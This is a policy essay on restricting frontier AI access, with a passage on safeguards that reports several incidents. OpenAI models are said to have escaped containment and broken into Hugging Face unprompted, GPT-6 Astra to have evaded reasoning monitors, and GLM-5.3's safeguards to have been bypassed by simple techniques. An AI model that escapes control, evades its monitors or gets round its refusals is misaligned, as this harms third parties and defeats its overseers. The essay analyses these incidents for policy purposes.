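| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
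| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

All of these estimates fall between two and seven months, but they differ on whether the gap is narrowing. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity, so that gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability, however, had grown from three months in an earlier estimate to four.

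Mozilla calculated that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, since a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5) and they gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5). I wouldn't rely on that date, because small changes in either rate would move it a lot, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

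The AISI tests show that the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. AISI staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity problems, from some that a data analyst might solve to others that need a decade's experience. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, which requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also warned that the results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

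The real gap is larger than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and developers may have had stronger ones in private for months. The open-weight models that people can run on modest hardware are also weaker. On Mozilla's chart, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware notes that these drops are larger than the four-month gap.

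### What the testers found in Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most careful public test of a single rival model. UK AISI and CAISI released it on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights.

One part used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into an attack in stages, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it never reached the last stage. The leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

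The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, for which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold in the network and had ten attempts.

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

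One success in ten is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks when told to.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A vetted partner might therefore get the 28.5 steps, but a criminal with an ordinary account would not. A weaker model that cooperates may already be more useful to the criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

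### GLM-5.3 and the ability withheld in April

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published them under a licence that lets anyone use them.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If that is right, anybody could download roughly the same exploit-writing ability less than five months after Anthropic withheld it in April. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), adds that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards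 between 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has lobbied in Washington over Chinese open-weight models, so its alarm needs checking against other testers' results, which partly support it. Irregular, a security firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But when Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model relied partly on code remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Such scores can overstate how well a model would do with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too.

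By November, the testing company Vals had compared an open-weight model with a restricted one in simulated attacks on company networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, which OpenAI gives only to trusted partners, completed 81%. These results come second-hand from *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, which also reports that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

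It is roughly true, then, that others can supply comparable AI after a delay, but this hasn't forced access open so far. More than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic's newest public model still refused to write exploits. Unlike the satellite companies, which resented their limits, Anthropic chose many of its own and defends them, so the pressure to drop them has to come from customers.

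Safeguards give some customers a reason to leave closed models. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used a GLM model instead, according to a summary of work by the research firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A developer that keeps losing legitimate security work to a free competitor might loosen its filters or verify more users.

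### What a hosted model has that a cipher lacked

Anyone can run a published cipher on their own computer without its inventor knowing, but every request to a closed model passes through its developer's computers, which lets the developer control its use. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to the finding of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through. In June the US government got two models switched off worldwide within hours, which it could not have done with a published encryption program like Pretty Good Privacy.

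Closed models won't spread the way encryption programs did unless someone steals the weights. But restricting access to one model doesn't limit what other models can do. If GLM-5.3 can write an exploit that Fable 5.2's filter blocks, the filter protects only against people who don't know about GLM-5.3 or don't bother to use it.

The other difference is that a frontier model has to be trained, so published methods are not enough to make one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, whereas encryption products came from dozens of countries.

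Scarce computing power limits the number of suppliers, but a given ability doesn't stay scarce for long. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Three years is 4.5 halvings, so a model whose computing cost $50 million in 2023 would cost a little over $2 million in 2026, even without cheaper hardware. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

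### Opening last season's ability

An AI model becomes outdated faster than a strong cipher does. A foreign encryption program with 128-bit keys was as good as an American one, and it stayed good because no government could search that many keys. Once it existed, the American restriction could no longer keep strong encryption from anyone who used it. A rival AI model that trails by six months makes available what was the frontier six months ago, but by then the developers of the restricted models have more advanced ones.

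Rival models therefore seem to limit how long it is worth restricting any particular level of ability, but they give no reason to open the newest one. Based on the cybersecurity figures above, that limit is roughly four to seven months. Similarly, the extra conditions that American rules place on satellites with no competitors normally lapse after a year, but the restrictions on AI have no written expiry date.

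A head start of a few months can be useful. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though this is Anthropic's own count. Flaws must also be fixed once they are found, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds them faster than organisations can fix them. If so, much of the head start is wasted.

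Using a model that trails the best ones also handicaps attackers less than one might expect. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An attacker with a list of neglected targets doesn't need the newest model. For this kind of harm, restrictions on closed models may already have lost much of their value. They matter more against attackers targeting well-defended systems, where reaching step 28 instead of step 17 could decide whether an attack succeeds.

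### Suppliers who might stop supplying

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the argument that rival models will force access open depends heavily on what Chinese companies and their government decide. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind by Raschka's figures when it came out on 1 December, and it is subject to American law.

China has the means to restrict its models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that any AI service offered to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment, and that developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. They mention this to show that Beijing regulates AI, but it also weakens their case that frontier AI can't be contained, since the same government could block the release of the next model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if, for example, somebody used Chinese models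 to attack Chinese interests.

Some developers are already making their models less open. RedMonk found that developers were taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that commercial motives were replacing safety reviews as the reason for the delay. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model, and Meta, which once led the field in open-weight models, kept its Muse Spark model closed. Training is expensive and free weights earn little, so developers may restrict access further whatever governments do.

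In late July the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models. Within days 235 companies had signed an open letter against limits on open models. Google and OpenAI were not among the first to sign, but they did so a day later. A ban would affect American businesses much more than foreign hackers, who could keep using the copies they already had.

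Existing copies of open-weight models can't provide lasting access to advanced AI. If China stopped publishing weights tomorrow, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be on thousands of disks, but they would fall behind newer models. By contrast, the encryption software of 1999 would have kept protecting messages even if foreign firms had never written another line of code.

### GPS, Galileo and the June shutdown

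Woodward and Rogoyski draw a different lesson from GPS. They argue that the possibility of being denied access, which remained after the civilian signal improved in 2000, was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS satellites and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. On this view, a restriction leads even allies to build competing systems, because nobody fully believes a promise not to use it. They think the problem is worse with AI, because access depends on private firms as well as on a government.

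The lesson is plausible for Galileo, whose supporters openly cited the fear of a shut-off, but fear of denial was probably not the only motive. Governments also wanted the industry, and Russia and China would have wanted their own military systems however reliable Washington's promises were.

Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the June 2026 shutdown had the same effect almost at once. By their account, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders (CAISI dates the release to 16 June). A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. They say none of this was a coincidence.

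The marketing was surely a response to the shutdown, but the models can't have been, because nobody trains and releases a model in a few days. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown, that Chinese open-weight models had risen from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the shutdown, and price explains it at least as well as politics. Traffic also overstates the shift, since closed models took 96% of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025.

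Governments, too, had started national AI projects before June. By April 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was tracking such projects around the world, and about 70% of them had a foreign partner, usually American. The shutdown demonstrated the risk of relying on foreign models, and President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Whether they act on that warning will become clear from budgets and contracts over several years, as it did with Galileo.

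Other countries will find AI harder to duplicate than GPS. A navigation system that works today will still give good positions in ten years if someone replaces the satellites, but a national AI model would fall behind within months unless its owner kept paying for new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski don't think any country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent frontier model. They advise the others to download open-weight models while they can and to keep the computers needed to run them.

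## Whether misuse of AI can be blocked without withholding the model

Rival models limit how long it is worth withholding a given ability, but a developer could open its model sooner if it could stop the dangerous uses and leave the others alone. The GPS case suggests an argument for doing so:

1. The Defense Department could stop degrading the GPS signal for everyone because it had learned to block hostile use in one region.
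2. AI developers can block harmful use too, by refusing dangerous requests, checking who their users are and monitoring accounts.
3. They can therefore offer their strongest models to everyone.

The argument's first step is broadly right, although the President's promise and pressure from industry also mattered. The argument depends more on whether AI safeguards work as well as a jammer, and on how much damage follows when those safeguards fail.

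### Refusing, checking and monitoring

Developers block dangerous requests by training the model to decline them and by running separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, relaxes one or both of these safeguards for approved customers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), customers in the Daybreak Blue tier get the company's general models without the classifier screening. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained for security work, which decline far fewer requests.

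OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Daybreak Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, answered 95%. Removing the outer screening barely changed how many of these requests were answered, so the model's own training must have produced most of the refusals.

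Refusing AI requests by subject resembles the acceptable use policy on the National Science Foundation's (NSF) internet backbone, which also tried to limit a shared service by purpose. AI developers can read every request, which the NSF did not do. But a website's owner and a thief may ask for the same security test of the site, so the request may not reveal its purpose.

Checking users resembles the encryption rules of the late 1990s, which let banks buy stronger products than other foreign customers could. OpenAI verifies identities and makes customers attest that their work is authorised. Since September 2026 it has also required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

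Monitoring has more in common with key escrow, the failed plan to keep spare encryption keys for investigators. But a hosted model needs no spare key, because the developer already processes every request in readable form. OpenAI also adjusts refusals based on what it learns about an account. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

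### How a safeguard differs from a jammer

A GPS jammer blocks the civilian signal for everybody within range, and the military decides when to switch it on. An AI safeguard operates everywhere, all the time, and has to classify each request. It therefore disrupts innocent users less than a jammer, which affects every airliner in the area, but it will sometimes block legitimate requests and allow harmful ones.

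Suppose people send a model a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and lets one through, but it also blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is dangerous. A developer can set the classifier to catch more dangerous requests, but it will then refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic accepted that trade-off when it brought Fable 5 back in July with a stricter filter.

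People who meet a refusal can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of refused requests from one account should attract attention, so developers combine refusals with monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents this layering as defence in depth. But it only works if the developer can tell that the attempts come from the same person.

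Enemies can also resist jamming, with better antennas and receivers, so the comparison can hold even though people can evade AI safeguards. But export controls cover some of that equipment, and each user needs their own. Evading an AI safeguard takes no special equipment, and people can share what they learn. If developers host the model, they can fix a weakness for all users at once when they find it.

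Unlike a jammer, an AI model can also do damage that its user never asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test, escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this kind of harm.

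OpenAI has since reported progress on keeping its models within bounds, but a setback in monitoring them. Its security model GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Violations fell from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, the model it adapted to make GPT-6 Cyber, could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to. Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall.

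All of these safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model, so publishing its weights would remove them. GPS never posed this problem, because giving people receivers did not give them control of the satellites. Even if the argument from GPS succeeds, it supports opening a hosted service but not publishing weights.

### Verified access as a way of opening

Encryption partly opened through approved groups, starting with banks, and Daybreak has grown in a similar way. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August and made it available to all Daybreak Red customers 87 days later. That day it also gave the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of them and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

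People can also benefit from a restricted model without access to it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike may build the Daybreak models into their own security products and services. A small firm that OpenAI would never vet could buy some of the protection from these companies.

Verified access has weaknesses that the encryption rules shared. A check can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do next. It also favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that verified access protects companies that can afford high-tier contracts while leaving the volunteers who maintain open-source software exposed to automated attacks. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI accepts applications from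 individuals and says it scans open-source code for free. But somebody who maintains a small program in the evenings is less likely to apply than a bank's security department.

Some approved researchers also told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The 2% completion rate makes their complaint understandable, although OpenAI chose difficult requests for that test and intends Daybreak Blue for more ordinary defensive work.

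Widening access in this way does not have to lead to public release. For encryption, the categories of approved buyers grew until most buyers qualified. The military GPS signal has had authorised users for decades but has never been opened to the public.

### Letting defenders go first

The strongest reason to expect verified access to lead to wider access is that it gives defenders time to find and fix the flaws a model can exploit. If they do, the model can do less harm when everyone has it.

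Security specialists call this strategy differential access. Under a version set out in 2025, developers would promote low-risk tools widely, vet the users of riskier ones, and give the most dangerous to a handful of defenders. In the extreme case, a government or developer would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences on their behalf. The strategy favours defenders that many others depend on, such as software suppliers, if they can keep the model secure. It also warns against shutting defenders out altogether, since attackers can steal a model or use an open-weight one that is only slightly behind.

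OpenAI says we are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI may favour the people protecting systems. Its main evidence is GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November 2026. According to the company, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws on the same testing system.

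These figures come from OpenAI, which was launching a product. Mozilla's severity ratings give the Firefox number some outside support. So does Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead's comment in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that the model found serious flaws even after earlier frontier models had helped harden the browser. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each working exploit. Criminal groups could afford that, which is a good reason for giving defenders access first.

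Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing the security news site CyberScoop, says all have been patched. Help Net Security reports fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. The more cautious accounts are more specific and probably more accurate.

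### How quickly the fixes arrive

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has been running longer and gives a better idea of the pace. It began with about 50 partners in April and later added around 150 organisations, which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May and had confirmed fixes for 97 of them.

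VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, went through Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project. It counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of the project's findings. That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not yet told them about roughly nine in ten of the findings. They had fixed about 9% of the flaws reported to them, excluding withdrawn reports. The true figure may be higher, since some fixes may not have been confirmed.

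People had to check each finding before passing it on, so reporting was a bottleneck as well as repair. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust data it would not release in detail. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the restriction did little to keep that ability from attackers.

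Open-source projects also have few people to do the repairs. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI and reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Too many AI-generated reports could overwhelm such a small team, so OpenAI has a security engineer review each finding in its open-source programme before a maintainer sees it.

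Once a fix exists, owners still have to install it. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that fully patching a flaw took a median of 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

Open-weight models trail on cybersecurity by four to seven months, which can be roughly compared with the time it takes to fix a flaw. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw. If the fix arrives at the end of that period and half the users install it within another 43 days, the total is 133 days, or about 4.4 months. A flaw found on the first day of restricted access might therefore be fixed on half the affected systems just as open-weight models become able to exploit it. Fixes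 for flaws found later would come too late, and the slower half of users would be exposed in either case.

The estimate is too pessimistic for some software. Browsers usually update themselves, so Mozilla can reach most of its users within days of finishing a fix. AI is also helping developers write patches faster. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote on 8 November that fixes were "now coming in faster than the new reports", which "sounds lovely if true". Equipment in power stations and hospitals will probably take much longer to patch, because operators cannot easily interrupt it to install an update.

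Defenders-first release therefore works best for software that a few competent organisations maintain and update automatically. For other software, giving defenders a head start of a few months reduces the danger but does not remove it. No developer has published how many fixes would justify giving everyone the unrestricted model.

### Why biology is harder

The argument assumes that defenders can use a dangerous ability to fix the weakness it exploits. In software they often can, because the person who finds a hole in a program can usually close it. If an AI model made it easier to produce a dangerous virus, the weakness would be in the human body, and defenders often could not fix it.

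Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, hospitals can detect outbreaks earlier, and researchers can use AI to design vaccines and treatments. But these defences take much longer to put in place than a software update. The first covid vaccines in Britain and the United States were developed exceptionally fast, yet they took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A vaccine against one virus may give no protection against another.

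Early access may still be worthwhile for biologists, who can do useful research with it. But their head start has no natural end point, because they cannot work through a list of weaknesses until few are left. Any wider release of these abilities has to rely almost entirely on refusals and checks. Developers have treated biology this way for some time. OpenAI says it set out stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the level it calls High in biology.

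### The harm from a single misuse

Whether imperfect safeguards are good enough depends on what happens when one fails. The table compares bad but plausible outcomes for the three technologies that governments restricted for security reasons and for two kinds of AI misuse.

| Technology | A serious misuse | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate GPS | A guided weapon hits the building it was aimed at | The size of the weapon |
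| Strong encryption | Police miss a plot they might have read about | What the plotters could do anyway |
| Sharp satellite images | An enemy finds aircraft on a base and attacks them | The enemy's weapons |
| AI used for hacking | An attacker exploits one flaw in thousands of organisations that run the same software | How widely people use the software and how fast they patch it |
| AI used in biology | Someone releases a contagious disease | The public-health response |

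GPS, encryption and imagery can each make an attack more effective, but its scale usually depends on something else. An accurate position is of little use to an attacker without a weapon. In hacking, the AI can supply the weapon itself, and the attacker can use it against many victims with almost no extra effort or expense. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the person who released it.

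These harms are only possibilities. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and people disagree about how much a model could help someone who lacks them. According to Rework, a software vendor, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold for serious incidents at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A single guided bomb can kill 50 people, so AI differs from the earlier cases only in how severe its worst harms could be.

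The expected harm from misuse is:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success

If each successful misuse does a thousand times as much damage, a safeguard has to let through a thousandth as many attempts to keep the expected harm the same. The Defense Department could accept gaps in its GPS jamming because the occasional attacker who used accurate GPS would do limited damage. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to misuse AI might be adequate against password theft but far too weak against attempts to cause an epidemic.

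The analogy with GPS therefore weakens as the possible damage from misuse grows. For the most dangerous AI abilities, nuclear technology is a closer precedent. The US government accepted imperfect safeguards for reactors but not for uranium enrichment, where a single failure could do far more harm.

### The uses that carry no such risk

One argument against withholding a model is that hardly anyone uses it to work on viruses or break into computers. People ask for help with essays, spreadsheets, legal letters and school physics, and withholding the whole model because of a few dangerous abilities would be like banning reactors to control enrichment. Anthropic's experience supports this, since even Fable 5's deliberately cautious classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

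Developers have largely accepted that misuse can be blocked without withholding the model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released it broadly anyway, relying on refusals and monitoring to prevent ordinary users from using that ability.

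A guarded model is less securely separated from its unrestricted version than a reactor is from an enrichment plant in a different building, because both versions hold the same knowledge and the classifier only restricts the answers. In 1946 Congress gave up trying to separate basic nuclear science from the technical information it wanted to restrict, and AI developers face a similar problem in fields where useful and harmful questions overlap. The drop in blocked requests on Fable 5.2 suggests that developers can improve the boundary with practice, but in November that model was still refusing most biology research.

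## Who decides, and whether AI changes too fast for gradual opening

Better safeguards would let developers open more of what they now withhold, but someone with the power to lift a restriction must also want to lift it. In the earlier cases, governments controlled the restrictions, so the companies that lost sales lobbied them. AI developers often set their own limits and can lift them without asking anyone.

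### Selling widely and holding back

Like the companies that lobbied in the earlier cases, AI developers earn more when more people can buy their products. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the company's IPO prospectus, as described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, or almost 12 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Revenue is growing fast, so the comparison exaggerates the burden, but Anthropic could hardly pay for these commitments by selling only to vetted partners.

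Quartz (2026) reported that when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a customer list curated by officials was not sustainable in the long term. In public, OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It wanted rules it could plan around and accepted that the government would have some part in them.

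Other interests favour restricting access. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce, partly because computing power is scarce. A GPS satellite can serve any number of receivers, and a software firm can copy a program at almost no cost, but every request to a frontier model uses chips that could have served another customer. Leicht notes that developers have repeatedly run short of chips, and that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. A developer that can sell all its computing capacity to its best customers loses little by turning others away, so it has less reason to fight a restriction than the satellite companies had.

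Developers also worry that rivals will distil their models. Leicht argues that a developer cannot earn back its research spending if competitors distil each model within six months. He therefore expects stricter identity checks and more political conditions on access, whether or not governments ask for them.

Exclusive access is also valuable to those who have it. Leicht suggests that the NSA would like to know which software flaws a new model can find before the owners fix them, because the agency may be using some of those flaws itself. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) predicts that the United States will offer allies delayed or weaker versions of its best AI, as it has sometimes done with weapons. The provider and Washington can keep changing a hosted model or cut it off, whereas a fighter aircraft stays largely as it was on delivery. Japan,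 Britain and Australia would then have to negotiate for better models and shorter delays. The article also argues that if the terms look arbitrary, allies will build their own systems or turn to Chinese suppliers, making American access less useful as a bargaining tool.

Ordinary users have so far had better access to new models than Leicht feared. He described a sequence in which a new model goes first to the security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to vetted firms, and after some months to everyone else through limited products. But two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, anybody could buy the guarded Fable 5 for $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. His prediction fits the less guarded versions better. He thought people would get unrestricted use of a model only once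 the next one had entered the sequence, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to its whole top security tier on the day it introduced the stronger GPT-6 Cyber.

Developers therefore have an interest in selling a guarded model to everyone and the less guarded one to a few. They were doing roughly this in November 2026, and no group of companies has as strong a reason to lobby against it as software firms had in the 1990s.

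### Who can overrule a company

A President, the White House or Congress could overrule the agency behind each of the earlier restrictions. No official has an equally clear power to make a company open a model it has chosen to withhold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI applied its own rules and decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month because it was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what it was authorised to do.

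Whoever controls a company's votes has the final say in its decisions. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, a special class of shares lets the founders run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. Outside investors, who have been able to buy shares since November, can press the company to sell more but cannot force it to.

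Officials find it easier to delay a release than to bring one about. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the White House has not published the framework for its voluntary reviews of new models, but Altman said that OpenAI "of course" took part when its turn came. Officials have much less influence over AI companies as customers. Washington was the satellite industry's main customer when it asked companies to withhold images of Iran. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google contracts of up to $200 million each, but American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company's revenue still grew by about 45% in the third quarter.

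Rivals are the closest thing to an authority that can overrule an AI developer's decision to withhold a product. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and claimed that it beat the best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A developer that withholds something useful may lose customers to one that sells it. But rivals can only apply pressure, and that pressure could end. Both companies have said that it would make sense to pace development, and if they agreed to do so, neither would push the other to release products sooner.

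### What a delay costs

The civilian GPS signal and the strong ciphers of the 1990s changed little while governments argued about them, whereas an AI restriction applies to a succession of models. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public, then released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later. How far behind a delay leaves people depends on how fast the best models improve.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said this length was doubling roughly every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure for METR's earlier chart. METR (2026) wrote in January that its original data showed the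 length doubling more slowly, about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

If the trend holds throughout a delay, the best models improve during it by:

growth in task length = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

At one doubling every four months, a three-year delay spans nine doublings, or growth by a factor of 512. The 18 days for which the government restricted Anthropic's models span about 0.15 of a doubling, or growth of about 10%.

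| Delay | Comparable case | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | The June licence requirement | 11% | 6% |
| 30 days | The longest voluntary government review | 19% | 10% |
| 1 year | The usual first term of an extra condition on a satellite | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | The normal limit on such conditions | 512 times | 35 times |
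| 10 years | The deliberate GPS error | 1 billion times | 145,000 times |

Suppose the best model can do a one-hour task when a restriction begins. After 18 days, the best model can do a task of about 66 minutes, so the June shutdown interrupted people's work but barely held them back. After three years, the best model could do 512 hours of work, or about 13 weeks of a full-time job, so anyone who then received the original model would be getting one long out of date. The formula should not be pushed too far, because the billion hours in the last row is more than half a million years of one person's work.

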